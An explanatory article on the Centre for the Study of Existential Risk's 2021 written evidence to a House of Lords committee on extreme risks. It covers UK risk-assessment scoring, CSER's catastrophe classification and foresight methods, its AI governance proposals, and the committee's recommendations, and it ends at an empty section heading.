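# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks (2021)

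## The inquiry and the risk assessment it examined

In January 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, sent written evidence to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The committee was examining how the Government assesses and plans for the most serious risks to the country. CSER's submission, numbered RSK0063, dealt with the classification of extreme risks and the tools for responding to them. The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, on 3 December 2021.

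CSER and the committee used the term "extreme risk" differently. CSER used it for both global catastrophic risks (very large loss of life or value across the world) and existential risks (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). The committee used it for any high-impact event that would damage many aspects of society at a global, national or regional level.

Martin Rees, then the Astronomer Royal, founded CSER in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in 2015. According to CSER's *About us*, they and their successors have worked mainly on biological risks, environmental risks, artificial intelligence and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The centre has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist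 who works on nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sonja Amadae* profile. In 2026 Amadae and colleagues launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons, described in the university's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*.

### The committee and its powers

A House of Lords select committee is a group of members the House appoints to investigate a subject. It gathers written submissions, questions witnesses in person and usually publishes a report with recommendations. The Government replies, but the committee cannot compel ministers to change anything. The Government replied to this committee's report in March 2022. CSIC, a Cambridge infrastructure research centre whose founding head sat on the committee, reported that the Government accepted many of the recommendations and said it was already pursuing others in its own way.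 The committee itself had ceased to exist when its report came out, according to the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* page.

The House appointed the committee on 15 October 2020 and reappointed it in May 2021, when a new parliamentary session began. Its remit was to examine how the country assesses and plans for risks in the context of "disruptive national hazards". Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom chaired the committee, which had twelve members. Two of them, Lord Rees and Lord Browne of Ladyton, had ties to CSER. British risk documents have sometimes used "hazard" only for events without malicious intent, but the committee also took evidence on deliberate attacks.

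The committee set out to answer four questions. The first three were whether the Government had a reliable system for managing risks, whether that system could adapt to extreme or unforeseen events, and whether it could cope with events that strike several parts of society at once. The fourth was how the rest of society should take part in assessment and planning.

The committee began hearings on 25 November 2020 and issued its public call for written evidence on 23 December. It heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions, the last on 23 June 2021, and received 99 written submissions. Officials and former government scientists appeared first. The committee next examined particular risks, including artificial intelligence, biosecurity and the nuclear industry, then heard from insurers, the armed forces, charities and local emergency planners. CSER staff gave oral evidence at two sessions.

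The members also read the less secret of the two versions of the Government's classified risk assessment. They used it to check their conclusions but did not discuss its contents in their report. Much of what the public can now read of that document comes from extracts that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released from 2023 onwards.

### How the National Security Risk Assessment worked

The inquiry examined the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which covers the most serious risks to the UK and its interests overseas. As of 2021, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office unit, coordinated the assessment and renewed it every two years. The edition then in use, from 2019, listed about 130 risks.

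The 2019 edition merged the Secretariat's National Risk Assessment, which covered domestic emergencies over five years, with its separate security assessment, which looked 20 years ahead. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) explained that a single framework would let officials directly compare malicious and accidental risks, at home and abroad, for the first time. But the new assessment covered a shorter period than either predecessor, including only risks that could plausibly occur within two years, and longer trends went into an annex of background papers.

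Government departments first looked for risks in their own areas. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, for instance, looked for environmental risks. Each risk then had to meet the thresholds in the Cabinet Office's guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released. Officials generally needed evidence that the event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the coming year. (The guidance also mistakenly gives this threshold as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%.) For an attack, credible evidence of a perpetrator's intent and capability, and of the UK's vulnerability, was enough. Officials could set a risk aside for later review if it fell below the threshold, if a more likely risk had similar effects, or if they had too little evidence to assess it. The last reason matters for the risks CSER studies, because there is no record from which to estimate the probability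 of an unprecedented catastrophe.

Next the department wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, the version of the risk it would score. The committee described this as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Departments consulted their chief scientific advisers, the intelligence agencies, industry and outside academics on it. The scenario was meant for planning, not as a prediction or an upper limit on what could happen. For pandemic influenza, the Cabinet Office used a pandemic like that of 1918, but noted elsewhere in the 2019 edition that "significantly more serious" ones were possible.

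The Secretariat asked independent expert groups to challenge the most cross-cutting scenarios. The guidance lists ten such groups, covering subjects from cyber security to behavioural science. Once a scenario had passed this challenge, the department filled in a spreadsheet on its likelihood and effects, and the Secretariat converted the impact entries into a score. The department's chief scientific adviser reviewed the result. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser and committees of officials and ministers then signed off the whole collection.

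Under the "Lead Government Department" principle, one department led preparations for each risk, and its Secretary of State was accountable for plans to prevent the risk, limit its effects or respond to it. The Secretariat helped departments and followed up with them, but it had no power to audit their plans formally. Local Resilience Forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, received paper copies of the less secret version and used them to write assessments for their own areas.

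### The scoring scales

Likelihood and impact each received a score from one to five. For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimated likelihood from historical data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weighed the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. Impact had seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Assessors scored the effects from zero to five, and the Secretariat combined the results into one overall figure.

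According to the committee, each additional point on either scale meant a tenfold increase. A risk with a likelihood score of 4 was therefore a hundred times as likely as one with a score of 2. For example, if a score of 2 meant a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, a score of 4 would mean 1 in 100.

The UK government's public *National Risk Register* (2020), however, described each step in likelihood as about fivefold. On that scale, the gap between 2 and 4 would be a factor of 25, and the 1 in 100 in the example would become 1 in 400. Either the classified and public documents used different scales or one of the descriptions is wrong. In the public register, the indicative impact bands rise about fivefold for deaths and tenfold for economic cost.

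| Impact level | Deaths in the UK | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| A (lowest) | 1 to 8 | under £10 million |
| B | 9 to 40 | £10 million to £100 million |
| C | 41 to 200 | £100 million to £1 billion |
| D | 201 to 1,000 | £1 billion to £10 billion |
| E (highest) | over 1,000 | over £10 billion |

The top band has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 800,000 would be rated the same on deaths alone. Such a scale distinguishes quite finely between small and large emergencies, but it cannot distinguish large emergencies from the global catastrophes that concerned CSER.

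Officials plotted the two scores on a grid coloured from green to red. Red risks were likely to need their own plans, while for many others the Government relied on general capabilities, such as the ability to handle mass casualties from any cause. The grid showed only single events. Officials listed risks that might share a cause or make each other worse, but did not score several occurring together. Chronic risks, which build up over years, were also hard to fit into this format, and departments had to rewrite them as an increase over a set period. The Cabinet Office acknowledged this difficulty in the 2019 edition and warned readers not to base decisions on a risk's position or colour alone.

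### The public register

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the NSRA. The Government published the 2020 edition on 18 December 2020, five days before the committee's call for evidence. *National Risk Register* (2021), by the security think tank RUSI, said the edition came out with "relatively little fanfare". The NRR was meant for local planners, businesses and households, and much of it is practical advice.

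The public version is also less detailed. Officials grouped the risks into 38 categories, partly because some of the underlying assessments were sensitive, and plotted each category at the average position of its risks. Readers therefore cannot tell how far the gravest risk in a category lies from the average. The 2020 edition also excluded COVID-19 from its pandemic score, because the Government treated the disease as a live emergency and gave it a separate case study. The Government has continued to publish the register, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) accompanies a newer edition.

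### The pandemic and the figure of 100 deaths

The Lords appointed the committee less than seven months after the UK's first national lockdown. Since 2010, the Government had placed pandemic influenza in "tier 1", its highest category of security risk. Roger Hargreaves, the Secretariat's director, told the committee that the UK had been very well prepared for pandemic flu and highly regarded abroad for it. By 18 November 2021, 166,730 people in the UK had died with COVID-19 listed as the cause of death. The committee compared that toll with the "100 fatalities" it said the Government had projected for a novel infectious disease.

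The figure comes from the "emerging infectious diseases" scenario on page 34 of the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017). That edition predates the merged NSRA and drew on the older National Risk Assessment. In the scenario, several thousand people in the UK would show symptoms and up to 100 might die. The Cabinet Office defined emerging infectious diseases as those that had recently been recognised or had become more common in a particular place or population over the previous 20 years, such as Ebola, Zika and Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS). On the same page, it separately estimated that an influenza pandemic could cause symptoms in up to half the population and between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths.

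The figure of 100 deaths was therefore never an estimate for a pandemic of any kind. Lord Arbuthnot, the chair, nevertheless presented it as one in a statement carried by Professional Security when the report came out. He said that the Government had been advised to expect up to 100 deaths "in the event of a coronavirus pandemic", and he repeated the point in the House of Lords (2023) debate on the report. MERS is caused by a coronavirus, which may explain his reading, but the 2017 register contains no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic. This omission is arguably a more serious fault than a low estimate would have been. The Government had published a range of deaths wide enough to include the actual toll, but had applied it only to influenza.

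The classified 2019 assessment gives the chair's complaint more support, because in it the Cabinet Office considered a coronavirus that crossed borders and still expected a moderate event. The scenario was an emerging respiratory coronavirus that might resemble the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea or form part of a global outbreak like that of SARS in 2003. The Cabinet Office gave it an impact score of 3, from 40 of a possible 245 points, with none for effects on security or international order. Pandemic influenza scored 5, from 113 points, and planners were to assume up to 820,000 excess deaths. The Cabinet Office had low confidence in the coronavirus assessment and rated the risk amber, below the red band.

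In 2016, officials concluded from Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, that the UK's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The same year, they rehearsed a large MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice and drew lessons about protective equipment and quarantine. The committee found that the Government had not implemented central lessons of Cygnus before COVID-19 arrived, so it rejected the defence that critics were relying on hindsight. The inquiry examined the system that had produced these scores and whether that system could be trusted with the other risks on the list. The committee left the handling of the pandemic to other inquiries.

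## What CSER argued and asked for

Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, led the writing of the centre's submission, and Lalitha Sundaram, Jess Whittlestone, Matthijs Maas and Tom Hobson shared the rest of the work equally. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, dated 28 January 2021, defines extreme risk, sets out two themes that the five thought people often neglected, and lists tools for responding. Much of it is a condensed guide to CSER's research, often giving a recommendation in one sentence with a reference to a longer paper. CSER researchers wrote or co-wrote most of the 56 works in the reference list.

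### Definitions, and COVID-19 as a test

Avin and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a threshold for global catastrophic risk. Some set it at the loss of 10% of humanity, or nearly 800 million people in 2021, and others at 10 million deaths. The submission lists as precedents the Black Death and a sharp fall in human numbers in the Late Pleistocene, tens of thousands of years ago. They added that nothing so extreme had happened in living memory. That is true for the 10% threshold but not for the lower one, because the Second World War killed several times 10 million people.

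When CSER wrote, the official global death toll of COVID-19 was just over 2 million, or 0.025% of the world's population, so the pandemic was below both thresholds. But official tolls are too low because many deaths go unreported and others result indirectly from disrupted health care. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore also estimates excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from past trends. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimated 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, including 10.4 million in 2021, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023.

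On this measure, the pandemic passed the 10 million threshold for a global catastrophe within a year of CSER's submission. Its toll of 22.1 million was about 0.3% of humanity, so it would have had to be more than 30 times as deadly to meet the other definition. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, reported that no definition had won general acceptance and gave thresholds of between 10% and 25% of the population.

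Avin and colleagues quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Humanity could not recover from such an event, so by definition none has ever happened. They still thought the risk plausible, partly because other species have died out, and noted that any response has to come before the event.

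Extreme risks, as CSER defines them, are complex and unprecedented, which makes them harder to assess than floods, earthquakes or terrorist attacks. CSER therefore asked the committee to make sure that any government risk assessment process could also handle extreme risks. This was its most direct request about risk assessment, but the submission does not specify what officials would have to change.

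### The three-part analysis

Avin and colleagues proposed breaking down each extreme risk into a critical system whose safe limits a threat exceeds, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either. A critical system is one that, when working normally, helps humanity survive in its current form. The scheme comes from a 2018 paper by Avin and five co-authors, including Martin Rees, who later sat on the Lords committee. The disease and climate examples below are from the submission, and the asteroid example is from the paper.

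| Component | Disease outbreak | Climate change | Asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical system | The human body: the disease kills a large share of its hosts | Agriculture | The food system, once dust blocks the sunlight |
| Global spread | Transport networks and human contact | The global weather system | Dust circling the Earth |
| Failure to prevent or mitigate | Nobody identifies and contains the outbreak in time | Conflicting interests let the damage persist | No means of deflecting the asteroid |

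An outbreak becomes a global catastrophe only if all three conditions hold. A lethal disease that spreads poorly will die out in one region, and a mild one can reach everybody without threatening humanity. COVID-19 spread worldwide and escaped containment, but it killed too small a share of those it infected to come near the 10% threshold. Planners can also look for ways to prevent each condition, such as treatments that reduce lethality, travel limits, or earlier detection.

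The submission mentions seven levels of critical system without listing them. In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (reprinted in 2024), Avin, Wintle and colleagues listed them as physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological and sociotechnological. The higher levels depend on the lower ones. A society needs living people, whose organs need working cells. Damage at the lower levels threatens survival directly. Higher-level systems such as health care and food supply keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks.

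The 2018 paper also divides the mechanisms of spread into natural global processes, networks that people have built, and replicators, such as viruses and computer worms, which copy themselves. It also classifies failures of prevention, which range from individual error to weak international enforcement. This helps distinguish cases that otherwise look identical. One pandemic might start because a government spent too little on monitoring animal disease, and another because a laboratory accidentally released a pathogen. Both might damage the same organs and spread through the same flights, but they call for different policies.

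The scheme was intended to reveal measures that work against several threats at once. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all darken the sky and ruin harvests, so ways of producing food without sunlight would help in each case. The paper acknowledges that a measure is not a priority just because it helps against several risks, since probability, cost and effectiveness also matter. The scheme supplies none of these, so it could help officials find and describe risks that the NSRA omitted, but it could not replace the scores they used to compare risks.

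### Assessing systems, and the role of injustice

Avin and colleagues called it "dangerously simplistic" to concentrate on individual hazards such as asteroids, new technologies or climate change. They argued that an earthquake is a risk only where people have built infrastructure it can bring down. Much the same hazard can therefore be harmless in one society and disastrous in another. This challenged the Government's approach, in which one department wrote and scored a scenario for each risk.

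CSER made three recommendations. Assessors should consider new technologies together with the institutions around them, for example by asking whether competition encourages companies or states to deploy unsafe systems. They should also count indirect harm, because heat stress or sea-level rise may not be an extreme risk alone but could become part of one in combination with food shortages, war or attempts to engineer the climate. Finally, governments should reduce weaknesses that leave society vulnerable to many hazards, such as the difficulty of reaching informed collective decisions in a crisis. CSER thought political polarisation and new technologies were making this difficulty worse.

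The same reasoning led CSER to recommend investment in systems that many responses depend on. It named the power and food systems, the systems people use to share information and make decisions, and mental health support in a crisis. An official working through a list of hazards could easily miss the case for this spending, because each hazard accounts for only a small part of the benefit. The submission does not test the argument on a UK example or estimate what any of these investments would cost or save.

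CSER's other theme was global justice. It argued that injustice between and within societies drives extreme risk by aggravating hazards such as climate change and conflict, and by leaving societies more vulnerable and less able to cooperate. It said rising inequality might "fatally undercut" efforts to reduce the risks. CSER also raised questions of fairness, such as who should pay to prevent climate damage when countries differ in both their emissions and their exposure. It added that future generations and politically powerless groups cannot demand justice for themselves.

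CSER presented the claim that inequality makes catastrophes more likely as a finding of its research but cited no source for it. Most of the works cited in that part of the submission deal instead with ethics, such as obligations to past and future people. The claim is plausible for climate diplomacy, where disputes over how to share the burden obstruct agreement, but the submission does not establish it for extreme risks in general. The policies CSER attached to the claim were modest. It mentioned its earlier proposals for an All-Party Parliamentary Group on Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers, and for a duty on government to consider the long-term effects of its policies.

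### Foresight

CSER's horizon scans of critical systems, such as ecosystems, use a method derived from the IDEA protocol, a form of expert elicitation whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate". *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it. Organisers recruit a varied group of about 10 to 20 people, because experience and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well. Each expert investigates the questions and answers them privately. For a quantity, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Experts give the extremes first so that the best guess does not limit their thinking.

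An analyst then rescales the ranges to a common level of confidence, usually 80% or 90%, by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by S/C, where S is the common level and C is the expert's confidence. For example, if an expert's best guess is 10, with a range of 6 to 20 and 50% confidence, the multiplier for an 80% range is 1.6 and the new range is 3.6 to 26.

The experts next see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and let experts question one another's reasoning, and they do not have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the low, best and high figures separately. In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. All but one gave a first-round estimate of 0.50 or less, but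 the one higher estimate raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.14.

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against a count, as they could with the starfish. Hemming and colleagues acknowledged that structured methods do not guarantee accuracy and recommended testing experts on questions with known answers. There is therefore a stronger case for using the protocol to look for early signs of trouble, as CSER did, than for using it to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

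CSER described other tools more briefly. Its researchers had asked experts to identify the most important open questions in fields including UK biosecurity. They held regular exercises on nearer-term developments in biotechnology and AI, in which a "red team" played the adversary to widen the range of scenarios. They combined theory with surveys to identify milestones in longer-term technology. They had also built a system that used volunteers and machine learning to find new papers on catastrophic risk.

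This experience led to the submission's main request on foresight, a greater capacity for "regular, transparent and formal" foresight and horizon scanning. Avin and colleagues wanted this within each risk area but considered it more important across them. They made the request to the committee, though only the Government could have carried it out. They referred members to an earlier CSER report, *Managing global catastrophic risks* (2019), for detail on risk management, decision-making and the use of futures analysis in government. The University of Cambridge's *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks* says the 2019 report contains 59 policy options. Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's executive director, said at the time that the UK was ahead of its peers in national risk assessment and horizon scanning but still needed new approaches to global catastrophic risks.

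### Proposals on AI

CSER's proposals on AI are spread across the submission's passages on foresight, policy, implementation and governance, with no section of their own. The red-team exercises were meant partly to anticipate misuse of AI. CSER also recommended investing in regulation, auditing and academic research to hold developers accountable for their systems, so that users could tell which developers deserved their trust. It did not say who should audit whom, or against what standard.

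On defence, CSER asked the Government to assess risks at the earliest stages of developing and buying new technology, and to keep somebody accountable for high-technology systems throughout their working lives, particularly in the armed forces. Faults are usually cheaper to correct before a contract is signed than after a weapon enters service, though this reasoning appears only in the submission's references.

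CSER's most ambitious proposal was for the UK to take an early lead in seeking international bans and arms control agreements on military uses of AI. Its chief concern was the combination of new technologies with nuclear forces, for which it cited a 2019 chapter by Avin and S. M. Amadae, later the centre's director. CSER thought the UK was well placed to lead because of its record in arms control, including its part in the Biological Weapons Convention.

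They also saw a "window of opportunity" to set international norms for AI while institutions were still taking shape. They asked the UK to weigh the trade-offs of centralising governance, since a single institution might have more political power but prove brittle or slow to adapt. They did not recommend a single world body. They called for cooperation across cultures and productive debate among AI researchers with different priorities. They saw AI as a help as well as a danger, and said the Government should explore its use in crises and prepare ethical reviews in advance so that urgency would not become a reason to skip them.

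In their January 2021 evidence to the Lords, Avin and colleagues did not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people might become unable to correct or stop an advanced AI system. Their concerns were misuse, unsafe deployment under competitive pressure, and weapons. CSER recognised the danger in its September 2021 response to a separate Cabinet Office consultation on resilience, to which four of the five people who wrote the Lords evidence contributed. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) listed "unaligned artificial general intelligence" among the existential risks. The term refers to an AI system with broad, human-level abilities whose goals conflict with human interests. The response also added details to the auditing proposal that were not in the January evidence, suggesting outside auditors, rewards for people who find safety flaws,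 and the sharing of reports on AI incidents.

### What the submission left out

The committee had published twelve questions, and Avin and colleagues said they were answering questions 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10. They did not list question 3, the one closest to the inquiry's purpose, in which the committee asked how the Government could make its risk assessment more rigorous, wide-ranging and consistent.

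CSER also shortened some of the questions it answered. It left out the part of question 5 that asked which risks the NSRA's entry criteria excluded, and the part of question 6 that gave the five-point scoring of a reasonable worst-case scenario as an example of current practice. The full text is in the call for evidence, which the House of Lords printed with its report. The submission never mentions the NSRA by name and proposes no change to the assessment's scales, two-year window or entry threshold.

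Outsiders could comment on the assessment without seeing the classified text. Johnson (2020), who wrote for the UK Computing Research Committee and misdated the submission by a year, answered all twelve questions in order. Johnson criticised the assessment for not specifically mentioning communication networks and asked for wider consultation of university experts on it.

CSER did have arguments about the time window, as its later submission shows. Maas and colleagues objected to the Government's suggestion that planning for "statistically unlikely" existential risks might be impracticable. They cited models in which the yearly chance of nuclear war could be as high as 1.17%, and calculated that at that rate a child born in 2021 would have a nearly 60% chance of living through one. Over two years, the chance would be only about 2.3%. A short window can make a risk look minor even when it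 is likely to occur within a lifetime. This would have been a strong answer to question 5, but CSER did not spell out such consequences in its January evidence.

### The dispute over existential risk

The submission cites work by Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Luke Kemp of CSER. Later in 2021 they published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. The paper does not discuss the evidence to the Lords, but it attacks the definition of existential risk used there.

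Cremer and Kemp objected that Bostrom's definition depends on a particular view of what the future ought to be. In the article that contains the definition, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. On that view, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be a disaster of the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubted that many people would agree. They traced the idea to three beliefs they considered uncommon: that humans should explore forms of life beyond their present biology, that the right action maximises total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh the needs of people alive today.

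They also thought the wording too vague for risk assessment. It does not specify how much potential must be lost, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, so two careful analysts could classify the same event differently. They also did not believe that anyone understood societies well enough to distinguish catastrophes that humanity would survive from those that would ruin its future.

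The sentence that CSER quoted does not mention technology, and readers can supply their own idea of a desirable future. Cremer and Kemp argued against that kind of defence, saying that an abstract definition can hide moral assumptions instead of removing them, though they accepted that most people would want to avoid extinction. The objection also hardly affects CSER's practical advice, because Avin and colleagues grouped catastrophic and existential risks together, and none of their recommendations depends on reaching technological maturity or on how the two categories are separated.

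In other respects, the submission already partly matched the critics' position. CSER asked who bears the burden of reducing risk and looked for weaknesses in society as well as dangerous technologies. It wanted people with different ideas of justice to take part in the discussion, and policies that could win "meaningful and authentic support from across society". Cremer and Kemp themselves named the 2018 classification as one of the few alternatives to the dominant approach, though they noted it offered no new definition of existential risk.

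The remaining difference was over who should decide which risks to accept. CSER's foresight methods collect expert judgements, and its proposals for public dialogue gave the public no defined part in that decision. Cremer and Kemp wanted democratic deliberation on it. CSER had moved some way towards this by September 2021, when Maas and colleagues recommended that the Government use citizens' assemblies to inform its decisions on reducing risk.

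## What the Lords committee adopted and what it left out

The House of Lords committee agreed with CSER that the Government planned too narrowly for disasters, but most of the disasters the committee had in mind were much smaller than those that concerned CSER. The committee's definition of extreme risk sets no minimum number of deaths, but the event must compromise "the strategic objectives set by the Government". This condition draws on the work of Suzanne Raine, a lecturer at Cambridge's Centre for Geopolitics. Raine argued that a risk register should cover anything that could thwart a country's aims, so the Government had to decide on its aims before it could fully assess the risks to them.

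The lower of CSER's two thresholds for a global catastrophe was 10 million deaths, but the committee's case studies included much smaller events. Among them were the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which disrupted travel for 7 million airline customers, and the partial collapse of a reservoir spillway in Derbyshire in 2019, which forced 1,500 people to leave their homes. The committee counted slow and irreversible changes, such as the collapse of ice sheets, as extreme risks, but it did not discuss human extinction. It came closest when it quoted the novelist Robert Harris, who told members that every civilisation collapses.

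### General resilience

The committee concluded that the NSRA was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". The committee mainly recommended building general resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock, including unpredicted ones. It wanted the Government to rely less on forecasting individual hazards and more on preparing for their common effects. For instance, a solar storm and a cyberattack could both cut off electricity, so reserve power supplies would help after either.

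Several witnesses had argued against planning only for specific hazards. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, partly blamed the failure over COVID-19 on "monomaniacal attention on pandemic flu". Sir David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who worked on risk communication at Cambridge, suggested starting with the effects of disasters and working back to the causes. Tim Watson, who ran a cyber security centre at the University of Warwick, warned that preparing for a list of specific hazards often damages general resilience.

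Jim Hall, an Oxford professor of climate and environmental risks, reported that 40% of the failures in tests of the electricity system caused other infrastructure to fail as well. He also reported that about 15% of homes in the country are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is itself at risk. Counting only the homes that might flood would therefore miss most of the households that a flood could affect.

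CSER had used similar reasoning to argue for investment in power, food and decision-making systems, but the committee did not cite CSER on this point. Their agreement is weak evidence that CSER influenced the committee, because many others made the same case, some with UK data to support it.

General resilience is also less useful against the gravest risks that CSER studies, because it helps people recover, and extinction can only be prevented. The committee favoured prevention, and cited research that found the benefits of reducing disaster risk average about four times the cost. It also wanted a short list of very high-consequence risks that need their own plans, but did not say which risks should be on it.

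### How the committee used CSER's evidence

The committee cited CSER's written submission twice. It cited the submission to support a statement that many witnesses wanted horizon scanning and scenarios built into risk assessment. It also quoted CSER as saying that countries need international agreements as well as national measures because many extreme risks are global.

The committee made more use of SJ Beard, CSER's academic programme manager, who gave oral evidence. Beard said that work on possible futures should be transparent and open to challenge, and should involve a diverse group of people, and warned against the "hype" around it. The committee also cited Beard's view that diversity protects against groupthink.

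These passages led to recommendations that only partly match CSER's. CSER had asked for regular, formal and transparent foresight, especially across different risk areas. The committee asked officials to make more use of futures techniques, in a recommendation mostly about training, pay and careers. It asked the Government to state which international agreements it wanted. It also called for a global system of disease surveillance, an idea it had heard from Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. It did not adopt CSER's proposal that the UK should lead on arms control for military AI.

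The committee wrote very little about AI in its report. Beard had appeared in a session on technological risk with Stephen Cave, who headed Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce and John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*. The committee drew on this session several times, but mostly for general points, such as Thornhill's on why senior leaders should take part in emergency exercises. It commented on the dangers of AI in only one sentence, which says that the four witnesses saw value in international efforts to tackle them. The footnote to that sentence names the wrong witness, Piers Millett of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had appeared at an earlier session.

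None of the recommendations mentions AI. The committee's report has separate boxes on space weather, biological security and the Derbyshire reservoir but none on AI, and the committee did not explain why.

The committee did not visibly use other evidence from CSER. Catherine Rhodes, CSER's executive director at the time, spoke to the committee about biosecurity, but the committee quoted other witnesses on that subject, chiefly Cassidy Nelson of the Future of Humanity Institute and Opi Outhwaite of St Mary's University. It also did not cite the detailed paper on foresight methods, which CSER said a team led by Clarissa Rios Rojas had produced. The committee recognised that poverty makes it harder for people to prepare for emergencies, but did not discuss CSER's proposals on behalf of future generations or its claim that injustice drives extreme risk.

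The committee also passed over CSER's three-part classification of catastrophes and recommended one by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Renn sorted risks into six classes named after figures in Greek mythology, using nine criteria such as probability, uncertainty and reversibility. "Cyclops" risks, such as earthquakes, would do great damage, but their likelihood is very uncertain. "Cassandra" risks, such as climate change, are likely and damaging, but people neglect them because the harm comes late. CSER's scheme is better at showing how a catastrophe would unfold, while Renn's groups together risks that need similar management. Governments in Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland had used versions of Renn's scheme.

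### The main recommendations

The committee's main institutional proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside government departments and headed by a new Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, keep a digital library of lessons from past emergencies and audit departments' preparations, which the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had no formal power to do.

Some witnesses preferred a dedicated minister. Letwin objected that no minister for resilience would be senior enough to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister spend money on "something that is not happening". The committee agreed that a minister would not solve the problem. It wanted the office's audits to go before Parliament each year and a new joint committee of both Houses to examine the Government's planning.

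The committee also proposed replacing the NSRA with a National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment. Officials would plot each risk's impact against the country's vulnerability to it, as well as against its likelihood. The committee noted that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which is at least one point on the five-point scale it described. Vulnerability is often easier to examine. For example, an inspector can find out how long a hospital's generators would last without knowing the chance of a blackout.

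Officials would also describe several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and some cascading scenarios, in which one failure causes others. Vallance and two of his predecessors, Sir John Beddington and Sir Mark Walport, had suggested using more than one scenario. The Government would publish the less secret version of the assessment except where this would directly endanger national security. The committee considered much of the assessment's secrecy unnecessary.

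### The two-year window

Official witnesses disagreed about how far ahead the NSRA should cover. Roger Hargreaves, the Secretariat's director, defended the two-year window, saying that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period and that its direction became less certain over a longer one. But Vallance said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, added that some risks can quickly go from unlikely to likely, and wanted officials to assess this "velocity" too.

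Suppose one risk has a steady 1% chance of occurring each year, while another starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. The chance that a risk occurs at least once is 1 minus the product of its chances of not occurring in each year. For the steady risk over five years, this is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

| Window | Steady risk | Growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Five years | 4.9% | 3.1% |

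The steady risk looks nearly seven times as likely as the growing one over two years, but only 1.6 times as likely over five. The main benefit of a longer window is that it reveals growing risks. If every risk were steady, a longer window would raise all the figures together and barely change their order.

The same example also supports Hargreaves's point. If the second risk grew by half each year instead of doubling, its two-year chance would hardly change, at 0.25%, but its five-year chance would be 1.3% instead of 3.1%. The doubling projection cannot extend to 15 years, because a chance that starts at 0.1% and doubles each year passes 100% in the eleventh year. Longer assessments depend heavily on judgements about trends, but a two-year window leaves the later danger out of the score without removing the uncertainty.

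The committee sided with Vallance and recommended a five-year window, with annual reassessment and more frequent checks on fast-changing risks. This partly restored the five-year view of the old domestic assessment. The committee also recommended a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most significant risks. The longer window would make a large difference to the assessed likelihood of some of the dangers CSER studies. At the 1.17% yearly chance of nuclear war that CSER researchers later cited, the risk is about 2.3% over two years and 16% over 15 years.

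### Where the reforms came from

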